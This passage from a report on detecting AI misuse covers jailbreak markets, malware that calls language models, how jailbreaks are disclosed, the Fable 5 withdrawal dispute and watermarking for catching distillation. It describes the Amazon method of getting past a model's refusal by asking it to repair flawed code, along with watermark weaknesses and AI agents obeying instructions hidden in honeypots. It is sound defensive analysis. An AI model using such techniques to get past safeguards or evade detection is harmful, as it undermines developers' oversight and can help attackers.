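The researchers identified eight underlying models, mostly by reading source code, watching network traffic or checking the platform's own page. For three services that hid their models, they trained a classifier on 15,114 answers from six candidate models. In tests on those six, 87% of its identifications were right. If a service used a seventh model, the classifier would still have labeled it as one of the six, but separate clues, such as a model's name in the network traffic, agreed with all three identifications. Better confirmation came in January 2024,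 when OpenAI retired two old models and the three services that the researchers had traced to them stopped working.

A later study, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), found that 32 of 16,106 listings from three forums concerned uncensored models, which answer harmful requests without a jailbreak. In both studies, about one listing in 500 was relevant.

In June 2026, the security company BI.ZONE published *Dark AI*, an analysis of more than 7,400 posts about AI from underground forums and Telegram channels. It found that over 77% of the posts were about getting around the restrictions of public models, 22% were about uncensored models, and about 1% were about using AI throughout an attack. BI.ZONE attributed a surge of discussion in December and January to the release of several major models. The surge is a sign of interest in attacking the new models more than of success.

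Criminals' discussions are a poor guide to what they sell. BI.ZONE estimated that only about 30% of the uncensored products were public models with a jailbreak added, like Kriminal, and that the other 70% were open models retrained to produce malicious material. If that holds for new products, then before considering any other evidence, a newly advertised criminal chatbot has about a 30% chance of being a jailbroken public model, and a lower chance of using one particular developer's model.

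The largest academic study is also the most sceptical. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) drew on a collection of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels, going back over 15 years. It found that criminals mostly used ordinary AI products and made little use of ones made for crime, and that safeguards seemed to be having a real effect. But it came out in March 2026, before Trim's product or Kriminal came to light, and it left out organised crime groups and governments.

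### Keys and prompts inside malware

Some criminals write malware that can generate new code while it runs by sending requests to a language model. Malware that uses a commercial model usually has to carry prompts and an access key, so investigators who capture a copy can find out which model it used.

In *LLM-Enabled Malware In the Wild*, a 2025 talk on research at the security company SentinelOne, Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro described two ways to search for malware that uses language models. The researchers first looked for model providers' API keys, which have recognisable formats, in a year of files from VirusTotal, where people upload suspicious files. They found more than 7,000 files containing over 6,000 different keys. Most of these were harmless leaks, according to Security Affairs' *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer*. So the researchers also searched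 for prompts and had a language model judge whether each one had a malicious purpose.

The search found MalTerminal, a program that used OpenAI's GPT-4. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had deployed it, so it shows only that somebody built such a tool. LameHug is better evidence of use, since Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro link it to campaigns by APT28, a Russian state hacking group. Intezer's *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference* explains that the malware sent its requests to Qwen 2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct through the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. That identifies the model but doesn't show a jailbreak, because a model may answer a request for routine computer commands without one.

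The company that issued the key can use it to look up the account and its other requests, and can disable the malware by cancelling the key. The company still needs to find out whether the account's owner made the malware or someone stole the key.

Investigators can also wrongly conclude that malware uses a language model, or miss that AI helped write it. Akamai found malware that disguised messages to its operators as traffic to a language model. Malware written with AI help, meanwhile, may contain no key or prompt. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) attributes VoidLink, a sophisticated piece of malware, to one developer with a commercial AI coding tool. Analysts at first thought that a coordinated team had built it, and the use of AI came to light through a security mistake rather than through analysis of the malware.

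### Talk, alarm and silence

Post counts can rise quickly without much change in crime. Flashpoint's *AI Threat Report* (2026) counted 17.4 million posts about AI and illicit activity in October 2026, nearly twice as many as in September. About 13.6 million were on Telegram, where sellers repeat the same advertisements across many channels. Just 440 sellers, each posting an advertisement once a day in each of 1,000 channels, would produce that many posts in a month. Flashpoint warns that its figures do not represent separate sellers or services. It also changes its search terms over time, which can affect the trend.

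Most of these figures come from companies that sell protection against the threats they describe. Hughes and colleagues warn that such companies have an incentive to present small experiments as a major phenomenon. ThreatDown's article on Kriminal, for example, includes an advertisement warning readers that they have "six months to prepare", though others can check the code on Kriminal's website. BI.ZONE also sells AI security tools, but its finding that none of the popular uncensored models it tested could produce a ready-to-use attack tool is more credible because it makes the threat look smaller.

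Analysts may also miss the most capable criminals. Someone with a valuable jailbreak has good reason not to advertise it, since developers read the forums. Flashpoint says in its *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) that criminals increasingly run models on their own computers and no longer need to ask for help in public. A fall in forum posts could therefore mean that criminals have lost interest, or that they have learned enough to work alone.

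### Checking a claim against the logs

If a jailbreak posted on a forum works, the developer can search its logs for the same wording from before and after the date of the post. Suppose three accounts used it in the month before and 80 in the week after. The early accounts may belong to the person who posted it or to people who got the technique from the same source. The later ones suggest that the jailbreak spread through the post, especially if their prompts repeat the post's spelling mistakes. Some of the 80 will be researchers testing it in good faith, so staff also need to look at what each account did next.

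A search for the exact text will miss people who reworded the prompt, and rewording can also defeat a defence. Shen and colleagues found that about 71% of their jailbreaks rarely worked on the version of ChatGPT OpenAI released in November 2023. But when they changed 10% of the words in the most effective ones, the success rate rose from 48% to 86%. If a posted prompt fails, staff should test variations before they dismiss the claim that it works.

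Staff could test a service by buying access, sending a harmless question with unusual wording, and searching their own logs for it. If the question appears, they have found an account behind the service. Buying access can fund criminals, so Lin and colleagues got approval from an ethics board and always asked for a free sample first. Sellers may also refuse, as one did when the researchers asked too many questions.

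In October 2026, a seller on the criminal forum Exploit advertised a hacking tool called Nexus Code and claimed it was built on Claude Mythos 5.1. Flashpoint reported the advertisement but noted that nobody had independently verified it. Anthropic could check the claim by sending a test question through the tool and searching its own logs for that question. If the question never reached the logs, the seller would probably be lying, unless the requests went through a customer with zero data retention.

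## Reports from researchers, companies and journalists

Criminals who sell a jailbreak try to hide it from the developer, but researchers who report one usually share the prompts, so the developer can confirm the weakness. The developer seldom learns from them whether attackers have also found it, because researchers discover jailbreaks by experimenting on the model rather than by watching criminals.

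Developers can sometimes guess whether attackers already have a jailbreak from how easy it was to find. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, cite research in which one of them combined simple public techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models. Criminals could have done the same, so they probably already had a jailbreak for those two models.

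Barton-Cooper and Gleave also mention reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members to jailbreak models for help with weapons and planning attacks. If the reports are accurate, they are evidence that attackers are using jailbreaks and that the techniques are spreading, but a developer can't search its logs for a technique without knowing what the prompts look like.

### Where outsiders can send a report

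OpenAI and Anthropic run bounty programmes that pay outsiders for jailbreaks that unlock help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Researchers have to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. In mid-2026 Anthropic added an unpaid programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. Anyone can submit a jailbreak there without signing an agreement. They can publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and can also report it to other affected companies.

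Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Researchers who find one have to report it through a feedback button, a general email address or someone they know on the right team.

Reports can also go through a third party, which helps when a flaw affects several companies and a report to one would leave the others uninformed. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. In April 2025 it published a note on two jailbreaks. One of them, called "Inception", affected products from eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek.

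Governments also receive reports. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (June 2026) reported that the US government was setting up a clearinghouse that would probably sort reports of jailbreaks. Journalists may hear from people who would never write to the developer, such as an intruder or a worried employee.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners for defensive security work.

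Researchers at Amazon soon found a way past Fable's safeguards. Anthropic showed their paper to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security. She explains in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable refused to review the code for security problems but repaired it when asked. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs. According to Anthropic, the model also produced code that demonstrated how to exploit one of the flaws.

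Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the finding, but the government heard about it almost by chance. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised it during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy did so that day, adding that other companies' leading models were also a concern.

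On Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026) that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", without further details. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from using either model, even those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, and Fable was offline by about 10 p.m.

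The government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July. The public had been able to use it for a little over three days before losing access for more than two weeks.

### The dispute over Amazon's finding

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who ordered the controls, wrote to Anthropic that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to Reuters. White House adviser David Sacks said on X that a trusted partner of both sides had found the jailbreak, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model, according to a summary in Fortune (2026). A senior official called the controls "a last resort", according to a Politico report cited by IAPP.

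The government's concern was reasonable. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people, so the safeguards on Fable matter a great deal. Officials who wait for proof of an attack may act too late. Kahn (2026) points out in *‘Fix this code’* that a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the same method to look for flaws.

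In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that Friday, Anthropic objected that the finding did not justify a recall. The company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. It agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but said they should do so through a transparent process set out in law.

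Anthropic later tested whether other models could do the same. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws as Fable. Every model Anthropic tried, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of an exploit.

This is good evidence that an attacker would have gained little from the results in Amazon's report, but weaker evidence about what else the method could have gotten Fable to do. Known flaws and flaws planted for a test may be fairly easy to find. It would be more dangerous if a request for repairs led Fable to find difficult flaws that other models miss. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but its published comparison covers only the examples in the report.

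Most outside experts who commented sided with Anthropic. Moussouris called the requests ordinary defensive work and argued that blocking them would make the model worse at that work. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised an open letter against the controls, and nearly 150 security leaders signed it. According to Kahn, the letter's main technical argument was that other models were already finding flaws and writing working exploits.

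The number of signatures is weaker evidence than it seems. Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read the paper, and she read it because Anthropic had asked for her opinion. The other signatories could assess what AI models can do in general, but not what Amazon had found. Some officials dismissed Moussouris as a "radical Democrat", but her politics have no bearing on whether Haiku could write the same exploit.

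The blogger thezvi took a middle position in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, concluding that there had been no jailbreak but that Anthropic should still have taken Fable down. A government may need to act in an emergency before anyone can check its reasons, and a company can comply while disputing them.

Before the relaunch, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tried the old and new safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong. But as Moussouris had predicted, the fix made defenders' work harder, because the classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often. In a later post, Moussouris complained of "trigger-happy guardrails".

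### Whether anyone had used the technique

Lutnick's letter was about what foreign military users might do. To show that they were doing it, the government would have needed evidence such as requests from accounts linked to a known hacking group for Fable to repair other organisations' code, followed by attacks on those organisations through the same flaws.

Neither the government nor Anthropic appears to have published anything of this kind. Anthropic said on 12 June that nobody had told it of a worrying jailbreak that had led to harm. That is only slightly reassuring, because Fable had been public for just three days and victims can take months to notice a break-in.

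Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* came closest to making a claim about a real adversary, connecting the controls to fears about China and Mythos. Outsiders can't judge this claim without knowing who supposedly had access or how they got it. It also has little to do with Amazon's finding, since someone who already had Mythos would have fewer safeguards to get past.

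Anthropic was keeping Fable requests for 30 days, so it could have searched them for the technique. But programmers constantly ask AI models to repair code. If, for example, they had sent 10 million such requests in those three days and attackers looking for flaws had sent another 100, the search would have returned all of them, and only about one in 100,000 would have been malicious. An unusual jailbreak prompt is much easier to search for, because few honest users would write one by accident.

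Staff could narrow the search to users who submit code that isn't theirs. This would work best for a company's private code, which outsiders should not have, and would help little with open-source code, which anyone may read and repair.

### A scale for how serious a jailbreak is

During the dispute, neither side could point to an agreed standard for how serious a jailbreak has to be before a company withdraws a model. After the relaunch, Anthropic published its draft rating scale, which it calls the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes:

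| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The output is at expert level, or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth of capability gain | It works on a single flaw | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
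| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

The total determines the jailbreak's level, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the assessors stop and rate the jailbreak CJS-0. The examples in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) include a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safeguards for many kinds of attack, rated CJS-4, and a harmless database attack from common tutorials, rated CJS-0.

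Assessors can raise the calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it if a narrow, unreliable jailbreak had produced a new critical flaw in widely used software, or if the developer had no quick way to block the technique. The rule prevents a company from lowering an embarrassing level after calculating it, but the company can still give low scores on the axes themselves.

Capability gain is the axis most open to dispute. According to Anthropic, weaker models could match everything in Amazon's report, which implies a capability gain of zero and a level of CJS-0, even though the technique was easy to use and, after Moussouris's post, public. An official who suspected that the technique could also unlock help with harder flaws would score capability gain higher and might reach a very different level.

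Anthropic illustrates this axis with Log4Shell, a flaw disclosed in December 2021 in widely used software. If a jailbreak had made an AI model find the flaw that month, when no other tool could, the attacker would have gained a great deal and the jailbreak would have been severe. Today the same jailbreak would gain the attacker nothing, because the flaw is well known and every scanner now detects it. The level therefore drops to CJS-0, even though the model does the same thing.

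Attackers exploited Log4Shell very widely once it was public. The scale would still correctly rate today's jailbreak zero, because it measures what the jailbreak adds, not how much damage attackers are doing with the flaw. A low level therefore doesn't mean that attacks are rare.

Discoverability can be misread in a similar way. It estimates how easily a technique could spread, not whether it has. A jailbreak newly posted online gets the full score even if nobody has tried it yet. If a trusted researcher finds another jailbreak after months of work and keeps it secret, it scores zero, even if a hacking group is already using it without the researcher's knowledge.

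Software security has separate measures for these questions. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* explains that the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), on which Anthropic modelled its scale, rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10. EPSS estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw within 30 days, and the KEV catalogue lists flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. US federal agencies used to set repair deadlines by CVSS scores, but the government has replaced that rule because severity alone was a poor guide to risk.

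The CJS scale has no counterpart to EPSS or KEV. Anthropic says it would immediately start deploying defences against the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers were using to cripple power grids or banks. But its staff would have to learn about the attacks from other evidence.

### The press report on Claude Mythos Preview

On 21 April 2026, Bloomberg revealed that unauthorised users had had access since 7 April to Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model that Anthropic had not released to the public. Unlike Amazon's report, Bloomberg's was about people who already had access. The report did not depend on a jailbreak, since someone can have unauthorised access to a model without getting past any of its safeguards.

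Public sources do not show whether Anthropic had noticed the intruders before Bloomberg's report. Staff may have noticed them and kept quiet while they investigated, which would suggest that the company's monitoring worked. Or staff may have learned of the intrusion from journalists, which would suggest that the monitoring had missed two weeks of unauthorised use of one of the company's most closely guarded models.

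Even if Anthropic missed the intruders, how much that should change anyone's view of its monitoring depends on how good they thought it was. If the monitoring had a 10% chance of noticing the intruders on any given day, they would have had a 23% chance of lasting 14 days (0.9¹⁴), so the failure would not be surprising. If the daily chance was 30%, they would have had less than a 1% chance of lasting that long. Fourteen days without detection would therefore be strong evidence against very good monitoring, but little evidence against mediocre monitoring.

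Press reports are also an unrepresentative sample of intrusions, because journalists are more likely to hear about intruders who talk. A spy service that obtained the same access would keep it secret.

### Reports that nobody answers

Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that the system for reporting jailbreaks is broken. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers, has had more success getting their attention. But the developers still dispute the severity of the flaws FAR.AI finds and decide for themselves when to fix them.

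A company that sends only an automated reply may still have read the report, since it can fix a problem without telling the person who found it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that developers may also avoid acknowledging reports because a written record could help someone sue them for negligence. That motive is plausible, but they give no example of a developer staying silent for that reason.

According to Tech.co's *Most AI Chatbots Easily Tricked Into Providing “Dangerous” Responses*, two researchers, Rokach and Fire, reported a universal jailbreak to several leading companies and called their responses "often inadequate". Many of the models were still vulnerable seven months after the jailbreak was discovered.

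A complaint from December 2026 concerns a jailbreak that Anthropic had marked as resolved. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that a researcher, working with colleagues at Carnegie Mellon's CERT, described seven jailbreaks in July. Two worked on Claude, and the researcher reported them to Anthropic. A few days before the company's stock market debut, the researcher tried one again and found that the same prompts still worked. The researcher says Anthropic did not answer reports about it.

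The jailbreak is called Inception, like the one in CERT/CC's note. If it is the same technique, it had been public for about 20 months and would get the full score for discoverability. Anthropic may have fixed it in one model and let it return in a later one, in which case "resolved" was true when staff wrote it. Developers can catch such failures by running every old jailbreak against each new model.

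Google says programmes for reporting jailbreaks are not the right solution because fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". It relies on the reporting tools inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences can use a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks, as the laboratory tests of rapid response showed. They also tried Google's tools and found that they could complain about a single answer but had no way to describe a method.

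Some secrecy is justified, because publicizing a jailbreak before it is fixed could help attackers. But Anthropic's weapons bounty forbids participants to discuss even resolved jailbreaks without the company's consent, and OpenAI's confidentiality agreement covers all prompts and findings. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that these terms don't clearly allow a researcher to warn a second company whose model has the same weakness. Without a warning, that company doesn't know what to search for in its own logs.

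### The evidence that developers lose

A developer that leaves a report unread can permanently lose evidence. If it deletes requests after 30 days and staff take 40 days to read the report, every request from before the report arrived is gone. Those requests were the most informative, because anyone who used the technique before the researcher reported it must have learned it from a source other than the report.

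Developers can also compare several reports to estimate how likely adversaries are to have found the same weaknesses. Suppose one team finds 20 jailbreaks in a model, a second team working separately finds 30, and 6 appear on both lists. The second team found 30% of the first team's jailbreaks. If it found the same share of all the model's jailbreaks, the model has about 100, and the two teams have missed about 56.

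An attacker with the second team's skill and time would then have about a 30% chance of finding any particular jailbreak. The true total is probably higher than 100, because both teams will tend to find the easiest jailbreaks. But a developer can't make even this rough estimate if the second team refuses to sign the agreement and so never reports what it found.

Slow fixes may also affect how attackers behave. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* models an attacker who can use a jailbreak now or save it for a more capable model. The chance that it still works halves every h months, while the capability of models doubles every τ months. If the value of an attack grows at the same rate as capability, then waiting t months multiplies the attacker's expected gain by:

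2^(t/τ) × 2^(−t/h)

An attacker who has found a jailbreak gains by waiting to use it if the jailbreak's half-life is longer than the time model capability takes to double. If jailbreaks have a half-life of 12 months and capability doubles every 6, an attacker who waits a year has half the chance of success but four times as much to gain, so the expected gain doubles. If quick reports and fixes cut the half-life to 3 months, the chance of success after a year falls to one in sixteen, and the expected gain falls to a quarter. The attacker then does better to use the jailbreak at once, which gives the developer a chance to see it in the logs. Where fixes are slow, a lack of attacks may only mean that attackers are waiting.

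Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to receive reports, grade them by a common standard, and notify every affected company and relevant government body at the same time. Researchers could publish their findings after a limited delay, and the organisation would release figures on how often people find jailbreaks and how long each company takes to fix them. Resilient Cyber also argues that an independent body should be responsible for the severity scale, because companies that grade weaknesses in their own models will have trouble convincing others that the grades are right.

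Part of this system already exists. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws to CERT/CC. The tool still depends on developers choosing to respond to the reports.

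## Canaries, watermarks and decoys planted in advance

A developer can also plant something unusual and watch for it to turn up where it should not. A planted mark can be stronger evidence than a resemblance noticed later, because the developer can calculate in advance how likely the mark is to appear by chance.

Suppose staff compare a rival's model with their own on 10,000 features, such as recurring phrases and odd mistakes, and each feature has a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching by coincidence. They should expect about ten matches even if nobody copied anything. If they had planted one feature with the same chance of matching and checked only for that, a match would be much harder to explain as coincidence.

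### Canary traps and canary strings

In a canary trap, each recipient of a secret gets a slightly different copy, so a leaked copy can be traced to its recipient. Elon Musk said in 2022 that Tesla had caught a leaker this way. Staff received seemingly identical emails, but each copy had its own pattern of single and double spaces between sentences. An email with ten such gaps has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible patterns, so a random pattern would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching a particular employee's copy. Even a match doesn't prove that the employee leaked the email, since a colleague might have used their computer. The trap also fails if the leaker retypes the email.

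A canary string is a unique piece of text that test developers put in a test's files so they can later check whether a model was trained on those files. BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tests for language models, contains a random identifier with over 10³⁶ possible values, so a model that can complete it was almost certainly trained on text containing it. OpenAI said in 2023 that parts of BIG-bench had accidentally got into GPT-4's training data, and it left the tests out of its published results. A researcher later reported that an early version of GPT-4 could reproduce the string.

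Reciting the BIG-bench canary string is only limited evidence that a model was trained on the test questions, because web pages about BIG-bench also quote the string. A model that can't recite it may still have been trained on the questions, since models don't memorize most text that appears only once or twice in their training data. An AI developer could put similar strings in its own confidential documents and check whether other companies' models can recite them, but the same limitations would apply.

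### Decoys for intruders

A decoy credential is a password or access key that has no legitimate user, so false alarms should be rare. In April 2025, an attacker stole credentials from the software company Grafana Labs and set off an alarm by trying a decoy among them. The company replaced the real credentials and said it had found no sign that the attacker reached customers' data.

An AI developer could also store a fake file of model weights near the real ones and raise an alarm if anyone copies it. A curious employee or an automated security scan may set off a false alarm, and an insider who knows which file is real can avoid the decoy.

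A honeypot is a whole decoy system, such as a server that looks easy to break into. Reworr (2024), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, hid instructions in one to find out whether AI agents were attacking it. An ordinary attack program ignores such instructions, and a person would probably be suspicious of them, but an AI agent may obey. Reworr also looked at how quickly each attacker responded, since an AI agent can usually reply faster than a person.

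In about three months, the honeypot recorded 8,130,731 hacking attempts, of which eight might have come from AI agents. Even a test that wrongly flagged only one ordinary attempt in a million would have produced about eight false alarms. The result is also from 2024, so it is a poor guide to how many attackers use AI agents now.

Newer honeypots adapt to the attacker. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) describes two that are meant to keep an attacking AI agent away from real targets. AgentSnare adds fake files and services based on what the agent has done so far, and AgentTrap gives fake responses that build on one another. Neither identifies the model behind the agent. Another system, BlackSea, gathers evidence of which model is being used by planting booby-trapped files that run code on the attacker's machine, which may be illegal in many countries.

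A safer way to identify the model might be to put an unusual phrase in the honeypot. An agent that reads the phrase has to pass it to its model, so the model's developer could search its logs for the phrase, as it could for a test question sent through a criminal service. But some attack agents skip any computer they suspect of being a honeypot.

### A watermark made of word choices

Developers can also mark everything their model writes. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word ("word" will do for both here). It gives every word in its vocabulary a score, converts the scores into probabilities, and picks one at random. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed changing this process slightly:

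1. Software combines the previous word with a secret key to produce a number that looks random but is always the same for that word and key.
2. It uses the number to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, for example of equal size.
3. It slightly raises the score of every green word.
4. The model picks its next word in the usual way, and therefore picks green words more often than it otherwise would.

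If only one word makes sense, such as "Obama" after "Barack" in many contexts, the model will almost always choose it whichever list it is on. If several words would do equally well, the higher scores tip the choice towards the green ones. Readers notice nothing, but anyone with the key can recreate the lists and count the green words. The strength of the evidence is:

z = (G − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

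T is the number of words, G is the number of green words, and γ is the green share of the vocabulary. The numerator is how far the green count exceeds what chance would produce, and the denominator is the typical size of chance variation in that count.

Suppose a text has 400 words and half the vocabulary is green. Someone who doesn't know the lists should use about 200 green words, give or take about 10. If the text has 240, z is 40 divided by 10, or 4. The chance of getting at least that many without the watermark is about 1 in 30,000. That is strong evidence that a single suspicious document is watermarked, but a developer who checked a million unwatermarked documents at this threshold would get about 30 false alarms.

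When Kirchenbauer and colleagues generated marked passages of 200 words, an average of 159.5 words were green, and a z threshold of about 4 caught 98.4% of the passages. The missed passages were mainly ones in which the model had little choice of words, often because it was reciting memorised text. The mark also survives substantial editing. In a stricter version that never uses red words, an attacker who knows the lists and changes 200 words in 1,000 can turn at most 400 red, because each change also affects the list for the next word. The remaining 600 green words still give a z of 6.3.

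Repetition can produce a false alarm. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", an article that repeats the name 100 times gets 100 green words from one coincidence. The detector should therefore count each pair of words only once.

### How a copied model picks up the mark

A model that trains on marked text learns to imitate its word choices, including the preference for green words. Researchers call this inherited trace radioactivity. It is usually too faint to detect in one answer, but a developer can ask a public model thousands of questions and count the green words across all the answers.

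If 51% of a suspect model's words are green, when half would be expected without the watermark, a 400-word answer would have about 204 green words, which gives a z-score of only 0.4. Over 100,000 words, the same 51% gives 51,000 green words, 1,000 more than expected. Chance typically moves the count by about 158, so the z-score is about 6.3, and the probability of a score that high without the watermark is about 1 in 8 billion.

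That figure is valid only if the developer removes repeated text first, because a few common phrases could produce a 1% excess. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) found that this was not enough. The researchers gave marked questions to a model that had never trained on marked text, and counted each combination of words only once. On average, the test put the odds of its result arising by chance at less than 1 in 10³⁰. This was a false alarm, caused by the model copying marked phrases from the prompts. The false alarms disappeared when the researchers also ignored phrases that appeared in the prompt.

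In their main experiment, the researchers used a Llama 2 model to generate 100,000 marked instructions and answers, then trained an older Llama model, the student, on mixtures of marked and unmarked text. With access to the student's weights but not its training data, they could detect the mark with less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of error when 5% of the training text carried it. When they could see only the student's answers, about 10% of the training text had to be marked.

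If the tester also knew which marked texts the student might have trained on, 1% was enough, even when the tester could see only the student's answers. An AI developer would know which texts these were if it had linked accounts to a distiller and stored the answers it sent to those accounts.

The inherited mark is also weaker when the software uses more of the preceding words to choose each green list, because the student sees each combination less often and learns less from it. Sander and colleagues found a very strong inherited mark when the software used one previous word, but with four it was close to what chance would produce.

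### Claude's watermark

On 11 August 2026, Anthropic announced that new Claude models would watermark their text because of the EU AI Act. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) explains that the Act requires companies to mark AI-generated content, and that models already on the market had until 2 December to comply. By December, Anthropic's list of watermarked models ran from Claude Opus 3 to Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that the watermark may be unreliable on several older models if a customer changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks words.

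Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) says the method is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024 and uses in Gemini. Blopig's *Claude now watermarks its text* describes SynthID-Text as a small tournament for each word. The method doesn't raise any word's score. With three rounds, software draws eight candidates from the model's ordinary probabilities, so a likely word may take several of the eight places. The software uses a secret key and the previous few words to give each candidate a random-looking 0 or 1 for every round. In each round, the candidates are paired and the one with the higher number advances, with ties broken by a coin toss. The last candidate left becomes the next word.

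Someone with the key can recalculate the numbers for every word in a text. In unmarked text they should average ½, and in marked text they average slightly more. For n words and m rounds, the score is:

z = (average − ½) / √(1/(4mn))

The watermark is weak wherever Claude has little choice about the next word. After "2 + 2 =" there is only one right answer, and code usually has to be exact, so most of the watermark in a program is in the comments. Short passages contain too few choices for reliable detection, and a complete rewrite removes the watermark, although light editing probably does not. The weakness on code is a serious problem for catching distillers, because coding is one of the skills they most want to copy.

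Nobody has publicly shown that Claude's watermark can detect distillation, and Anthropic does not list this among the watermark's purposes. The large campaigns in Anthropic's September report had taken place by July, before the watermark existed. The best available evidence comes from laboratory tests of SynthID-Text on other models.

### Tests of SynthID-Text on copied models

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, trained a student model on 200,000 watermarked questions and answers, then looked for the watermark only in its output. The mark was obvious when SynthID-Text based it on one previous word, but undetectable when it used two. Raschka, in *How Claude’s Text Watermarking Works*, says that Claude's version uses four, though Anthropic says only "a few". If Raschka is right, a simple count of a distilled model's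 word choices would probably not reveal the mark.

More recent tests had better results. In *TextSeal*, Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026) found a clear SynthID-Text mark in a student trained on about 2,400 marked maths solutions, even though the watermark depended on the three previous words. They had the student's weights and the exact solutions it had trained on. Anthropic could sometimes be in a similar position, since several of the labs it accuses publish the weights of some models, and it may have kept the answers it sent them.

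Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, developed a test that needs only the suspect's answers. They generated marked text with the real key and with 999 decoy keys that nobody had used before. For each key, they calculated how a small third model would change if it trained on that text, and did the same for the suspect's answers. After removing the changes that unmarked models also cause, they ranked the keys by how closely each matched the suspect:

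p = (1 + number of decoy keys that match at least as well as the real one) / 1,000

If the suspect never trained on marked text, the real key has the same 1 in 1,000 chance of coming first as any decoy. The testers therefore know the false alarm rate in advance, as they do with a canary string.

| Test of SynthID-Text | Previous words used | What the testers had | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | 1 | Student's answers | Clear mark in 30,000 words |
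| Pan and colleagues | 2 | Student's answers | No mark in 1 million words |
| Sander and colleagues, 2026 | 3 | Student's weights and training texts | Clear mark |
| Chang and colleagues, counting words | 3 | Student's answers | 4% of students caught |
| Chang and colleagues, ranking keys | 3 | Student's answers | 78% of students caught |

All the students in the table trained only on marked text. Chang and colleagues used a different watermark and varied the share of training text that carried it. Their test did no better than chance when the share was 10% or less, and it caught more than 90% of students once the share reached 75%. A large lab may mix copied answers with so much other material that this test would miss them.

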